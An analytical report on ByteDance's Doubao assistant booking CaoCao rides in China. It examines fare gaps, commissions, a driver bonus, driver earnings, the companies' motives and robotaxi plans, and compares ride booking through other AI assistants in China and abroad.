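On 24 June, the car website 网上车市 published fares for a 2.5 km trip. Doubao quoted 14 yuan for a budget car and 17 yuan for a slightly better one, while CaoCao's app quoted 10.5 and 12.9 yuan for the same trip and classes. Doubao was 3.5 yuan (33%) more expensive for the budget car and 4.1 yuan (32%) more expensive for the better one. Someone who took the budget car to work and back 22 days a month would pay an extra 154 yuan a month by booking through Doubao.

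The website attributed the comparison to unnamed people who had tried the service, but it didn't say when they checked. A business column published a few hours earlier, *豆包学会了打车，却还没学会挣钱* (象先志, 2026), said that a reporter from the Chinese outlet Red Star Capital Bureau had also found Doubao more expensive for the same trip, but the column gave no prices. The two articles may describe the same trial, so it's safer to treat them as one piece of evidence.

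One trip can't show how large the gap usually is. Ride prices change with demand, so two quotes taken a few minutes apart can differ even in the same app. Prices can also differ between customers. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) describes a test in which 174 American volunteers checked dozens of routes in 18 states. Uber and Lyft routinely charged different volunteers different prices for the same ride at the same time. CaoCao may not do this, but if two people made the June comparison from separate accounts, some of the gap could come from the accounts rather than from Doubao.

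Nobody seems to have published a test of Doubao in which the same people request each trip in both apps at the same moment and note the price before and after discounts. A few dozen routes would probably be enough. Researchers have run much larger tests in China, including one by Fudan University in late 2020, which Wu reported on in *Researchers took over 800 trips using Chinese ride-hailing apps*.

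Zhidongxi's trial in Beijing is of little help in comparing fares. Its reporter was quoted about 2.4 yuan per kilometre, compared with 5.6 yuan for the budget car on the 2.5 km trip. But the quote was for the discounted long-trip class, and short rides usually cost more per kilometre because of the minimum fare. The reporter also didn't check the price in CaoCao's app.

Even less is known about prices since the September launch. 陆 wrote on launch day that Doubao showed a price for each type of car, but gave no examples. No later trials are known, so the gap may have changed or disappeared.

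### Coupons or commission?

网上车市 said the price was higher because CaoCao's coupons did not work in Doubao and because the fare included Doubao's commission for bringing in the customer. The website stated both reasons as fact, without evidence.

The coupon explanation is the easier one to check, because ride-hailing apps normally show the full fare as well as the deduction. CaoCao's coupons include discounts for new customers, money off fares above a certain amount, and distance-based discounts. If CaoCao's full fare for the budget car was also 14 yuan, coupons explain the whole difference. 网上车市 implied that CaoCao's lower prices were after coupons but didn't print the full fares. 象先志 wrote only that coupons were "perhaps" the reason.

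If coupons explain the price gap, its size depends on who is booking. A new customer with a generous welcome coupon would save a lot by using CaoCao's app, while a regular customer with no coupons left would pay the same in both. The estimate of an extra 154 yuan a month would then be too high for most commuters.

The commission explanation has less support. No source gives a rate or shows that ByteDance charges a commission on rides at all. To account for the whole gap, the commission would have to be about a quarter of the Doubao fare (3.5 yuan out of 14). CaoCao could also pay a commission out of its own share of the fare, without raising the price.

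The prices don't show whether the gap comes from a discount or from a commission that CaoCao added. CaoCao's two quotes were 75% and 76% of Doubao's, which looks more like a percentage discount than a fixed sum off, but a commission charged as a percentage of the fare would produce the same pattern.

The two explanations may also be connected, since the commission could be why passengers can't use their coupons in Doubao and so pay more. When passengers book in CaoCao's own app, CaoCao owes no commission, so it can afford a discount, and coupons give people a reason to keep using that app. If CaoCao accepted coupons in Doubao, it might have to pay for both the coupon and a commission on the same ride. This is a guess, but it fits the way companies commonly use discounts to bring customers to their own apps.

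CaoCao may have made its coupons usable in Doubao since June. The analyst Chen Liteng's complaint in September about payment and membership schemes suggests it hadn't by then, but Chen didn't mention coupons.

### Is the convenience worth the price?

Doubao mainly saves the passenger from opening another app and entering a destination. This helps most when someone is already asking Doubao about a restaurant and would otherwise have to copy its address, and least when a commuter's usual ride app already has their home and office saved.

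No one seems to have measured the time saved. If it were half a minute, a passenger paying the extra 3.5 yuan would be paying 420 yuan per hour saved. Some people would accept that in the rain with a suitcase, but probably not every morning. Checking whether CaoCao's app is cheaper also takes time, and could easily use up the half-minute.

陆's article ends with the broader objection that users mainly want the best-value fare and the best route, which ordering a car through AI can't yet provide. This follows comments by Chen, but 陆 doesn't attribute it to him. Chen argued that people weren't yet in the habit of booking rides through AI and would need time to form it. He saw more value in using AI within ride-hailing itself, where platforms could use data on what passengers want to improve dispatch.

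The objection is right about price, because Doubao had only one supplier in September and could not look for a cheaper car elsewhere, however good its language model was. The criticism of routes is weaker, because a CaoCao driver can take the same roads whichever app the passenger uses. Doubao could affect the journey more by choosing a better pickup point or telling the user that the metro would be faster.

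Ordering by voice may be worth more to people who struggle with menus, such as those with poor eyesight, unsteady hands or little smartphone experience. Without Doubao, they might have to hail a taxi or ask a relative to book for them, so CaoCao's discounted fare may not be the right comparison. An extra 3.5 yuan could be a reasonable price for ordering a car themselves.

Doubao removes some of the difficulty, but the passenger still has to read the prices, tap a button and find the right car in the street. No published trial has included passengers who have trouble with ordinary ride apps, so it's unclear how many of them could book a ride without help.

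### The extra 2 yuan for drivers

CaoCao labels Doubao orders in its drivers' app. According to press reports quoted by 象先志, the message on these orders says the platform will pay the driver a 2-yuan "surprise service fee" for serving the passenger well. DoNews, citing *21st Century Business Herald*, described the fee as a reward for completing the order. The driver might also need a good rating, or at least no complaint, but no report explains the conditions.

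象先志 doubted the report, arguing that at such an early stage the companies would gain more by subsidising passengers than drivers. That makes sense if the aim was to attract customers, but in a limited test the companies may have cared more about avoiding bad rides, especially with reporters among the passengers. The payment would also have cost little, at 20,000 yuan for every 10,000 rides. Several outlets reported the same amount, but they may have relied on one source.

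CaoCao presumably pays the bonus, since the message appears in its drivers' app and calls the money a platform fee. ByteDance could be reimbursing CaoCao under their agreement. Passengers could also be paying through the higher fare, in which case the 2 yuan would account for more than half of the 3.5-yuan gap on the budget car. There is no evidence for this, but Amap did fund drivers' bonuses this way during the 2026 Spring Festival, when it added 2 to 10 yuan to fares at busy times and passed all of it to drivers (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

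陆's report on the September launch does not mention the bonus, and no later report shows whether it continued after the test. No driver who has taken a Doubao order seems to have spoken publicly about it.

The 2-yuan bonus matters more when the fare is low. It would add about 7% to the average CaoCao order, which was 28.9 yuan in the first half of 2025, according to the interim report of CaoCao Inc. (2025). Didi's average order in China was about 25 yuan in the second quarter of 2026, based on the 90.4 billion yuan of transactions in DolphinResearch's *Overseas Debut* (2026) and the 3.65 billion orders Zhang reported. On the 14-yuan ride in the June comparison, 2 yuan is about 14% of the fare.

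The driver doesn't receive the whole fare, so the bonus is larger relative to the driver's pay than to the fare. If CaoCao kept 20%, the driver would earn 11.2 yuan from the 14-yuan ride, and the bonus would add nearly 18% to that. The 20% is illustrative, as no figure for CaoCao's cut in 2025 or 2026 has been found.

### What drivers earn

A platform's cut of the driver's fare is separate from any commission it pays to an app like Amap for bringing the passenger. China's transport ministry (交通运输部) told local officials in its 2023 plan, *2023年推动交通运输新业态平台企业降低过高抽成工作方案*, to get the main platforms to lower their maximum cut, or their membership fees for drivers, and publish the new limit. A published maximum gives drivers some protection, but it doesn't show what a platform takes from an average trip.

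Platforms also waive their cut temporarily. For the 2026 Spring Festival, Didi and Amap gave drivers passes that let them keep the whole fare for a limited period, up to 264 hours (11 days) at Amap. At the illustrative 20% cut, such a pass would give a driver nearly 6 yuan more on an average CaoCao fare, almost three times the Doubao bonus.

The average CaoCao driver is getting less work, according to the company's accounts. Passengers' spending rose by 13.6% in the first half of 2026, but the number of active drivers rose much faster, CaoCao's interim results show. Spending per active driver therefore fell by 17%, from about 3,300 yuan a month to about 2,700. The monthly average for 2025 as a whole was about 3,100 yuan, calculated from figures in CaoCao Inc.'s *Annual Report 2025*.

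These amounts are too low to be a full-time driver's takings. In the first half of 2025, CaoCao handled 2.1 million orders a day and had 554,000 active drivers a month, or fewer than four orders a day per driver. The 17% fall may mean that CaoCao recruited more occasional drivers, not that its full-time drivers earned less.

City governments' figures are more useful because they include orders per car. 汕头市政府's *汕头市出租汽车市场运行监测指标信息发布报告（2026年上半年）* (2026) covers Shantou, a city on China's southern coast where CaoCao also operates. In the first half of 2026, the average ride-hailing car there completed 13.6 orders a day, drove about 150 km and took in 235.9 yuan, or about 17 yuan per order and 1.6 yuan per kilometre driven. The report doesn't specify whether this is before or after the platform's cut. Drivers typically also pay for electricity or fuel, and often for car rental.

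A year earlier, the average was 14.6 orders and 243.9 yuan a day, according to 汕头市政府's *汕头市出租汽车市场运行监测指标信息发布报告（2025年上半年）* (2025). Competition increased over the following year, as the number of cars with ride-hailing permits rose from 5,400 to 8,712 and the share of operating cars with fewer than ten orders a day rose from about a third to more than half. In both reports, the city advised people to look into incomes and order numbers before taking up the work.

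Figures from Shantou give a rough idea of what the bonus could add, although the city is smaller than Beijing, Hangzhou or Suzhou and isn't a launch city, so drivers who receive Doubao orders may earn more. A Shantou driver with two Doubao orders a day would earn an extra 4 yuan, less than 2% of the car's daily takings. Even if all 13.6 of the car's daily orders came from Doubao, the bonus would add only about 27 yuan. An extra order would add more than the bonus on a single ride, at about 17 yuan before costs, but only if Doubao brought in passengers who wouldn't otherwise have booked a car.

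## Why do ByteDance and CaoCao want rides in a chat app?

ByteDance probably wants rides in Doubao mainly to get people used to buying things there, because the commission on rides would be tiny next to its spending on AI. CaoCao wants new sources of passengers, since map apps and other aggregators supply most of its rides and charge it for them. It may also hope to prepare passengers for driverless cars.

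ByteDance doesn't seem to have explained its reasons publicly, so they have to be inferred from what Doubao already sells, second-hand sales figures and the views of business writers. CaoCao's position is easier to check because its stock exchange filings show what it pays for passengers.

### What Doubao already sells

王 wrote that in the shopping test of March 2026, a user could ask Doubao for a good office mouse for about 100 yuan, and it would choose products, write buying advice and attach links. Group-buying deals followed in May.

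ByteDance also decided to charge for some of Doubao's functions, and in early May it published prices for three plans, at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month. Annual plans cost 688, 2,048 and 5,088 yuan, about 15% less, according to Cheng in *Doubao prepares paid subscriptions as ByteDance seeks AI returns*. The paid functions were due to start in late June, so subscriptions had earned almost nothing when the ride test began.

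Doubao's known shopping results are modest. The figures come from two Chinese business outlets, LatePost and 36Kr, and DoNews repeated them in its June column. LatePost reported that people bought about 10 million yuan of goods a day through Doubao in the first half of 2026. The app's revenue, mostly commission on those sales, was less than 1 million yuan a day. DoNews doesn't explain how LatePost got these numbers, and ByteDance does not appear to have confirmed them.

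Doubao had about 100 million daily users in December 2025, so 10 million yuan a day is roughly 0.1 yuan per user. If nearly all the revenue came from commission, ByteDance kept at most about a tenth of each sale.

36Kr reported that shoppers had become more willing to follow Doubao's recommendations since April, and that over 3% of those who opened a product card and read the whole page went on to buy. That rate excludes everyone who ignored the card or stopped reading partway. If 1,000 people saw a card, 100 opened it and 50 read to the end, a 3% rate would produce one or two sales.

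No newer figures for sales, revenue or subscribers seem to have come out by early December 2026. Doubao's monthly audience grew by about a fifth between March and September, but if spending per user stayed the same, sales would have risen to only about 12 million yuan a day. Meanwhile, the average user opened the app less often, which gives ByteDance another reason to add things to do in it.

### Do rides get people to buy other things?

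DoNews explains the ride service as a way to get people into the habit of buying things in Doubao. Choosing a product or a restaurant deal can take a while, but someone who needs a car can ask for one, confirm and wait. People also need cars fairly often. After a few rides, they may feel comfortable paying in Doubao and later buy a dinner voucher or an office mouse there. DoNews calls it a familiar rule of the internet business that frequent purchases lead to infrequent ones.

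王 similarly argues that an app that only answers questions and writes text struggles to keep users, so ByteDance adds real-world services. In 王's account, users then learn to ask for what they want instead of tapping through menus, and some stop opening specialised apps.

A first ride in Doubao could also make later purchases easier, even for someone who hasn't formed a habit. The ride requires the user to share a location and set up a way to pay, so the next purchase takes fewer steps if ByteDance uses the same checkout for goods and vouchers.

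The assumption that people take rides often is questionable. CaoCao handled about 2.1 million orders a day in the first half of 2025 and had 38.1 million monthly active users, or fewer than two rides per user per month. Many of them also ride with other companies, so their total is higher. But the average Doubao user opened the app 72 times in September, so for most users, rides would be a small part of what they do there. Daily commuters are an exception, but they gain the least from ordering by chat.

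Many passengers also compare prices in aggregators rather than always taking the first car offered. A passenger who notices a price gap like the one reported in June may begin to question other prices too, such as that of the office mouse.

ByteDance could test the argument fairly easily by comparing how much similar people who were and weren't offered rides spend on goods and vouchers over the following months. It would have to include everyone who was offered rides, because those who actually order a car are mostly keen users, who probably buy more anyway. Douyin has offered rides since January 2025, so ByteDance may already have some idea of the answer, though it doesn't seem to have published one.

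A narrower version of the argument seems more likely to hold, namely that rides help sell things people must travel to. A user might ask where to eat, buy a voucher for the restaurant and order a car there in one conversation. At a hypothetical 5% commission, ByteDance would earn 10 yuan on a 200-yuan voucher and 1 yuan on a 20-yuan ride. If one passenger in ten bought a voucher they would not otherwise have bought, the vouchers would earn as much as the rides.

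### What would a million rides a day earn?

As a hypothetical example, suppose that people order one million rides a day in the app, at an average of 20 yuan, and that ByteDance keeps 5%. It would earn 1 yuan per ride:

1,000,000 rides × 20 yuan × 5% = 1 million yuan a day

That is 365 million yuan a year, which would at least double the revenue LatePost reported for the app. But it would take a million rides a day, about 3% of all the orders the transport ministry counts. CaoCao probably handles about 2.4 million a day across 215 cities, if its average fare has stayed near the 28.9 yuan of early 2025. It could hardly supply a million from three cities.

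The income would still be very small compared with ByteDance's AI spending. At the end of 2024, the Chinese brokerage Zheshang Securities estimated the company's capital spending for 2025 at about 160 billion yuan, according to DoNews. That included about 90 billion for AI computing, with the rest for data centres and network equipment. The commission would cover 0.4% of the computing spending, which comes to 247 million yuan a day.

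This comparison is rough because the 160 billion is a broker's estimate for last year, and much of the equipment serves ByteDance's other apps and its cloud customers. But even if Doubao accounted for only a tenth of the AI computing, a million rides a day would pay for about 4% of the app's share. Under more generous assumptions, with an average fare of 28.9 yuan and a 7.5% commission, ByteDance would earn about 2.2 million yuan a day from the same million rides, still less than 1% of the full computing bill.

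Subscriptions could bring in the same money with far less effort. About 441,000 people on the 68-yuan plan, or one in every 950 of Doubao's September users, would pay about 30 million yuan a month, or a million a day, before any app store fees. ByteDance does not seem to be in a hurry, though, since 36Kr reported that the company would not judge Doubao in 2026 by the share of users who pay. Selling the Doubao model to other companies is a much larger business, with a 2026 revenue target at Volcano Engine of 15 billion yuan, or about 41 million a day.

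The commission on a ride would at least cover its AI costs. ByteDance charges outside customers 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens for its Doubao-Seed-2.1 Pro model. At those prices, a booking that used 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 0.09 yuan, compared with a commission of 1 yuan. ByteDance's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, and a simple booking may not need its best model.

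The free conversations are the larger expense. At the same list price, 1 yuan pays for about 33,000 output tokens, or 72 answers of about 460 tokens each. One ride a month might therefore pay for the text an average user receives, not counting input tokens or any images or video. But covering all 419 million users this way would require about 14 million rides a day, more than 40% of the national total.

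ByteDance is therefore unlikely to be offering rides mainly for the commission. The service makes more sense if it leads to other sales or keeps people from switching to another assistant, neither of which would show up in ride revenue.

### How much does CaoCao depend on aggregators?

ByteDance had few large partners to choose from. Alibaba, which owns Amap, has its own assistant, Qwen, and Didi has built one into its app. CaoCao had less to lose by letting passengers order through another company, because most of them already ordered that way.

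By CaoCao's own count, aggregators supplied 49.9% of its rides by value in 2022, 73.2% in 2023 and 85.4% in 2024. Across the Chinese market, only 31% of ride-hailing orders came through aggregators in 2024. One aggregator alone supplied 42.5% of CaoCao's ride value that year, and the next two supplied 11.8% and 10.4%.

CaoCao chose to use aggregators because they gave it a large supply of passengers without the expense of persuading each one to install another app. They also helped it enter 85 new cities in 2024. From 2022 to 2024, the aggregators charged 7.2% to 7.5% of the value of the rides they supplied. On an average fare of 28.9 yuan, that would be about 2.1 yuan, almost the same as the bonus CaoCao's drivers reportedly received for a Doubao order.

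The total has grown with the business, as figures from CaoCao Inc. and from CaoCao's latest interim results show:

| Period | Value of all rides (billion yuan) | Commissions to aggregators (million yuan) | Commissions as a share of ride value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 17.0 | 1,046 | 6.2% |
| 2025 | 23.4 | 1,565 | 6.7% |
| First half of 2026 | 12.4 | 829 | 6.7% |

The last column divides the commissions by the value of all CaoCao's rides, including those booked in its own apps, so it is lower than the rate the aggregators charge. It also gives a rough idea of how dependent CaoCao has become on the aggregators since 2024. They supplied around nine-tenths of its ride value in the first half of 2026 if they still charged 7.2% to 7.5%, and less if they had raised their rates.

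In that half-year, CaoCao paid more than twice as much in commissions as it lost. Leaving the aggregators would not necessarily make it profitable, because it would also lose most of its passengers. Finding passengers directly costs money too. In 2024 CaoCao spent 22.8% of its ride value on attracting customers, and commissions made up only 6.2 percentage points of that. The rest includes passenger discounts, which it also gives on aggregators. In 2023, while CaoCao was moving more of its business to aggregators, the overall cost fell from 22.2% to 18.1%.

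Still, CaoCao wants to rely on them less. It says in its 2025 annual report that it is working to attract more users directly, so that a larger share of its traffic is "organic", meaning that people come to CaoCao by themselves.

### Is Doubao a way out or another middleman?

Chen Liteng, the e-commerce analyst, told Yicai in September that orders from AI apps could make CaoCao less dependent on traditional aggregators. But Doubao is itself much like an aggregator, so ByteDance can charge for referrals, change how it presents CaoCao's cars or stop offering them.

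Whether Chen is right depends on where the Doubao passengers come from. In 2024, 85 of every 100 CaoCao rides came through aggregators and 15 through CaoCao's own apps. If Doubao takes over five of the aggregators' rides, aggregators supply 80, but outside apps, including Doubao, still supply 85. If the five come from CaoCao's own apps, outside apps supply 90, and CaoCao depends more on other companies. If the five are rides CaoCao would not otherwise have had, outside apps supply 90 out of 105, almost the same share as before.

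None of these cases leads more people to book with CaoCao directly. That would happen only if some passengers discovered CaoCao in Doubao and then switched to its own app. The app's lower prices in June would have given them a reason to switch, though ByteDance would be unlikely to welcome that.

CaoCao could gain some bargaining power, however. It gets more than two-fifths of its business from one aggregator, so it has little room to refuse if that aggregator raises its commission or moves CaoCao's cars down the list. Another large source of passengers would make refusing less risky. But Doubao would have to supply many rides for this to work, and there is no sign yet that it does. If Doubao took over 100,000 rides a day from aggregators, about 4% of CaoCao's estimated total, and charged no commission, CaoCao would save 2.1 yuan a ride. That is about 77 million yuan a year, or an eighth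 of its 2025 loss.

Being the only supplier in Doubao is a more immediate advantage for CaoCao. On Amap, a rival can win an order by charging one yuan less, which could not happen in Doubao in September. CaoCao may have accepted the deal mainly for this reason, although there is no known guarantee that it will remain the only supplier.

If ByteDance adds other ride-hailing platforms, CaoCao could find it harder to compete in Doubao than in a map app. A map app can show a long list, and a passenger may scroll down to the fifth offer, but a chat assistant tends to recommend one option or a few, as Doubao did when it suggested CaoCao's discounted class to Zhidongxi's reporter. The recommended platform might then get most of the orders, and ByteDance could charge a high price for that position. CaoCao's best protection would be to work with several assistants, as the person who spoke to Yicai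 expected it to do.

CaoCao says in its annual report that it wants more passengers to come directly, but its interim results describe a move from "traditional standalone apps" to "diversified intelligent entry points", with Doubao as the example. The second strategy may well bring in more orders, but more of them will come from apps CaoCao doesn't control.

### What could CaoCao learn from Doubao's users?

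Chen also thought CaoCao could collect data on what people ask for and use it to send cars to the right places. CaoCao already forecasts demand with its dispatch system, CaoCao Brain. With better forecasts, drivers spend less time waiting or driving empty, and passengers get a car sooner.

A conversation can contain much more than an ordinary order, which has a pickup point, a destination and a time. Someone might tell Doubao on Thursday that four friends are going to a concert on Saturday and need to catch the last train home. CaoCao could use this to estimate how many larger cars to have near the concert hall at half past ten. Even a request that ends without a booking can be useful, because it may show that the price was too high or the wait too long.

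But the conversation takes place in ByteDance's app, and CaoCao sees only what ByteDance passes on. To supply a car, CaoCao needs the pickup and drop-off locations, the chosen type of car and any special request, but it doesn't need to know about the concert. Neither company has said whether they share anything else, and sharing more would raise privacy questions.

Aggregators don't give CaoCao detailed information about their users. Doubao could be an improvement if CaoCao's agreement with ByteDance provides more, but nothing published shows that it does.

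CaoCao already records over two million rides a day, so a few thousand more from Doubao would add little to its knowledge of where people travel. The chat requests would be more useful for learning how people describe what they want. If many users ask for a quiet car or help with luggage, CaoCao could add those as options.

### 100,000 robotaxis by 2030

CaoCao wants to be ready for AI assistants partly because it expects to run far more self-driving cars. It plans to deploy 100,000 robotaxis and 100,000 self-driving delivery vans by 2030, according to a company announcement that 财经网 published on 18 June, the day CaoCao signed its agreement with Douyin Group. The announcement also describes Robo OS, a system meant to take requests from AI agents, match them with vehicles and manage the trips.

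The fleet had 140 robotaxis in June 2026, up from 90 when CaoCao issued its annual report earlier in the year. It would have to more than quadruple every year to reach 100,000 by the end of 2030. WeRide, a Chinese self-driving company, had about 3,400 vehicles at the end of July, according to AutoTechInsight's *WeRide reports 73% rise in H1 2026 revenue* (2026). That count covers all its Level 4 vehicles, which can drive themselves without human help under set conditions, so it may include more than taxis.

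CaoCao is counting on the Eva Cab, a car designed as a robotaxi from the start. It has been developing the car with Geely, and mass production should begin in 2027, according to KrASIA's *CaoCao Mobility looks to robotaxis for growth* (2026). The plan requires an average of about 25,000 robotaxis a year from 2027 to 2030. In 2025, CaoCao sold 15,346 vehicles of all kinds, most of them for human drivers. Geely could build cars at that rate, but CaoCao would also need permission to run them, places to charge and clean them, and enough passengers.

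It would also need a lot of money. If each robotaxi cost 100,000 yuan, a round number for illustration, the fleet would cost 10 billion yuan. At the end of 2025, CaoCao had about 1.2 billion yuan in cash and 7.2 billion in borrowings. Geely or outside investors might own the cars instead, as local partners already own many of the cars on CaoCao's platform.

The target of 100,000 robotaxis first appeared in June, with the new strategy. The annual report had said only that Geely expected to deploy robotaxis on "a certain scale" by 2030. An admiring article, 证券时报's *发布RoboX战略，落子香港，曹操出行加速AI转型和全球化布局* (2026), repeats the 2030 date but says only that the Eva Cab will reach 100,000 gradually after production starts. The target is cumulative, so it may include cars that CaoCao has already retired by 2030. It is best read as an ambition, since the company has published no yearly schedule to measure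 it against.

CaoCao wants robotaxis because they would save most of what it spends on drivers, whose earnings and bonuses took up about four-fifths of its revenue from rides in 2024. Some of the saving would go on the vehicles and on staff who monitor them remotely. A robotaxi also costs money while idle, so CaoCao would need a steady flow of orders, and AI assistants could be one source.

Chen also suggested that ordering through an AI app could prepare people for driverless rides. This seems the weakest argument for the partnership, because someone can be happy to order a car by chat and still refuse to ride in one without a driver. They will probably worry about safety or who will help with a suitcase, and ordering by chat does little to address either concern.

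Doubao orders could give CaoCao useful practice for running robotaxis. A human driver can phone the passenger if the pickup point is slightly wrong, but a robotaxi depends much more on having the exact spot from the start. Robotaxi passengers will also have to ask software, rather than a driver, to turn down the heating. CaoCao said in September that passengers could make such requests in Doubao.

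CaoCao has been testing robotaxis in Suzhou and Hangzhou since February 2025, and both cities have the Doubao service. That would make them convenient places to try the two together, but there are no reports that Doubao users can order a robotaxi.

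## How do other AI assistants book rides?

Alibaba's Qwen began offering rides in March 2026, before Doubao did, and drew on many ride-hailing platforms instead of one. Didi opened its own assistant to all its users the same month. Outside China, ChatGPT and Gemini usually prepare a ride and leave the passenger to confirm it in the ride company's app. Uber counted four rides from outside assistants in one week, and no other ride company is known to have counted them.

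### Qwen and Amap

Alibaba owns both Qwen and the aggregator Amap, so it didn't need an outside partner. When it connected the two in December 2025, Alibaba (2025) said Qwen would use Amap's live traffic data and its database of more than 200 million places. At first Qwen could only show travel options on cards, and users had to open Amap to book. Since 23 March 2026, users have been able to choose a car type, book and pay in Qwen, according to Caixin's *Alibaba’s Qwen Launches AI Ride-Hailing Feature to Rival Didi* (2026).

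陆 reported that users can also add stops and book in advance. Neither function appears in the accounts of Doubao's service. According to 王, the cars come from all the platforms on Amap, so if one company has no car nearby, another may.

The only known figure for rides in Qwen is that orders over the Qingming holiday in early April were up more than 1,500% on the week before, according to 齐鲁晚报's *千问AI打车上线两周* (2026). Without a starting number, this could mean a rise from 1,000 orders to over 16,000 or from 100,000 to over 1.6 million. The comparison is also with the first days of a feature less than two weeks old, and people travel more on a holiday.

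Qwen reported a much larger number, more than 120 million orders, in the first six days of its Spring Festival campaign, which offered 3 billion yuan of free orders. This was weeks before it could book rides. 爱范儿's *AI 打车，拿到“大结果”了吗？* (2026) points out that the campaign showed that the ordering system worked and that free goods attract people, but not how many would come back without them. Caixin put Qwen's monthly users above 300 million by the end of February, while QuestMobile counted 167 million in May. The two sources may have counted users differently, but a fall after the free orders ended would not be surprising.

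Amap also has a ride assistant, and in July it upgraded the one for its premium cars, according to a press release that 财经网 published as *高德AI专车升级* (2026). In the release's example, a user asks for a car to the airport for a family of three, with an elderly passenger and someone who gets carsick. Amap sends a petrol car with the windows already open and tells the driver to drive smoothly. The upgrade launched first in cities including Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Chengdu. Someone who already uses Amap for directions can therefore order a car by voice there and has little need for a separate assistant.

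### Didi's Xiaodi

Didi owns the assistant Xiaodi and dispatches the cars. It began testing Xiaodi in public in September 2025, according to Caixin, and opened it to everyone in March 2026. Passengers use Xiaodi inside Didi's app, so Didi owes no other app a commission on the ride.

Xiaodi translates what a passenger says into more than 90 service tags, such as fresh air, a large boot or smooth driving, according to 环球网's *滴滴2026Q1财报* (2026). Didi's software can use the tags to match passengers with cars. This is easier for Didi than for ByteDance, because Didi can add a tag and change its dispatch software to act on it. When Zhidongxi's reporter asked Doubao for a woman driver, it could only attach a note for CaoCao. A tag for smooth driving is useful only if Didi knows which drivers brake gently, and Didi bases the tags on more than ten years of operating data.

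Didi does not seem to have published how many rides people book through Xiaodi. Didi's orders in China rose from 39.4 million a day in the first quarter of 2026 to 40.1 million in the second, but an increase of less than 2% could easily be seasonal.

### Didi in WeChat

Didi also takes orders through an assistant it doesn't own. On 8 June 2026 Tencent began letting developers connect their services to WeChat's AI functions. Caixin's *WeChat Opens AI Agent Ecosystem for Food Orders and Flight Bookings* (2026) reported that Didi joined at the start, along with Meituan and the travel companies Trip.com and Tongcheng. WeChat users would be able to order Didi's standard, premium and discounted rides by text or voice. TMTPOST's *DiDi Integrates Ride-Hailing Network into WeChat AI Agent Ecosystem* (2026) reported that carpooling would follow, along with a service that sends drivers to take customers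 home in their own cars.

WeChat's assistant, Xiaowei, works through the mini-programs that companies already run in WeChat, so a passenger can order a car without leaving the app. WeChat has more than a billion users, but few of them could try this in June. According to *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers* (Cheng, 2026), WeChat's AI programme was still in internal testing. Tencent then released Xiaowei to a small number of users on 22 June, the day the press discovered Doubao's ride test.

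*Chinese Super App WeChat Starts Testing AI Assistant for Ordering Takeout* (Zheng, 2026) describes a Yicai reporter's test of Xiaowei, which involved ordering a milk tea, not a ride. Xiaowei took about a minute to find the right drink and produce a link, and the reporter then only had to confirm the payment. By October, *AI出行大时代的东风渐起* (巨潮WAVE, 2026) described voice ordering of Didi cars in WeChat as a working service. No order figures are known. Didi is the only ride-hailing platform among the partners named in June, although Meituan and Trip.com also run aggregators and could offer other companies' cars.

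### Outside China

Uber announced its link with ChatGPT in October 2025. Passengers would see a range of fares and arrival times in the chat and finish the booking in Uber's app, according to a company statement quoted by Restaurant Dive. *How to use the new ChatGPT app integrations*, a guide from that December, described the link as available only in the United States and only for immediate rides. Those limits may have changed since. In November 2026, 爱范儿 reported that ChatGPT and Anthropic's assistant, Claude, both still sent users to Uber's app to finish booking.

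Bolt, which offers rides in Europe and Africa, launched a similar link with ChatGPT in all its markets in August 2026. ChatGPT shows an estimated fare, possible routes, the driver's arrival time and a convenient pickup point, then transfers the details to Bolt's app, according to ITWeb's *Bolt brings ChatGPT ride requests to SA* (2026). Thorpe's *Bolt adds ride-hailing to ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Bolt planned to allow payment inside ChatGPT later in the year. Yango, which operates in more than 25 countries, including in the Middle East, South Asia and Africa, has offered exact prices and route planning in ChatGPT since April, according to ProPakistani's *Yango Ride's New ChatGPT Integration Enables In-Chat Trip Planning* (2026).

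According to UC Today, a trade publication, Bolt probably sends people to its own app to keep control of payment, safety and the final fare. This also preserves Bolt's direct relationship with passengers. But it adds a step for them, when they already have to connect Bolt to ChatGPT before they can ask for a price.

Google's Gemini books rides by operating the ride company's app on the phone, the method ByteDance tried in its phone assistant. Gemini fills in the trip and the user confirms it. When the feature launched in March 2026, it worked with Uber and Lyft on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and was available only in the United States, according to SamMobile (2026). Google's help page, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, now also lists South Korea and Pixel 10 phones, but the feature isn't available on Pixels in South Korea. It is still in beta and works only in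 English.

Amazon's Alexa+ can complete a ride booking by voice. The user links a ride account and asks for a car, and Alexa lists the options and asks about anything unclear. Once the user confirms, the ride company charges the default card on the passenger's account, according to Amazon's *How to Book Rides with Alexa+*. Users choose among the ride services Amazon supports, and iAfrica names Uber as one of Amazon's partners.

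Alipay+, a payment company that connects digital wallets across borders, has partnered with Grab, the largest ride company in Southeast Asia. In September 2025, it announced that its travel assistant, Voyager, could book Grab cars inside those wallets (Alipay+, 2025). This mainly helps foreign visitors, who may not have Grab's app.

| Assistant (owner) | Who supplies the cars | Does the user leave to book? | Competing suppliers | Availability in the latest known reports |
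|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | CaoCao | No | One | Beijing, Hangzhou, Suzhou |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Platforms on Amap | No | Many | China |
| Xiaodi (Didi) | Didi | No | One | All users of Didi's app in China |
| WeChat's AI services (Tencent) | Didi | No, but the order runs through a mini-program | One named | China, limited test in June 2026 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Uber, Bolt, Yango | Yes, for Uber and Bolt | Depends on the country and the apps the user connects | Uber: US in December 2025; Bolt: all its markets; Yango: over 25 countries |
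| Gemini (Google) | Uber and Lyft in the US | Only to confirm | At least two in the US | US and South Korea, on certain phones |
| Alexa+ (Amazon) | Uber | No | User picks a supported service | Supported Alexa devices |
| Voyager (Alipay+) | Grab | No | One | Southeast Asia |

### Four rides in a week

Uber said in an earnings call on 4 November 2026 that it handled about 320 million rides and deliveries in the week around Halloween, and that other companies' AI agents brought in about 500 of the deliveries and four of the rides. That is roughly one order in 635,000. According to *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026), DoorDash and Airbnb also reported very little business from outside agents.

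The count excludes Uber's own AI tools and people who asked an assistant for a ride but gave up. It may also miss people who checked a fare in ChatGPT and then opened Uber separately. But even if Uber missed 99.9% of such rides, the true number would be only 4,000 a week.

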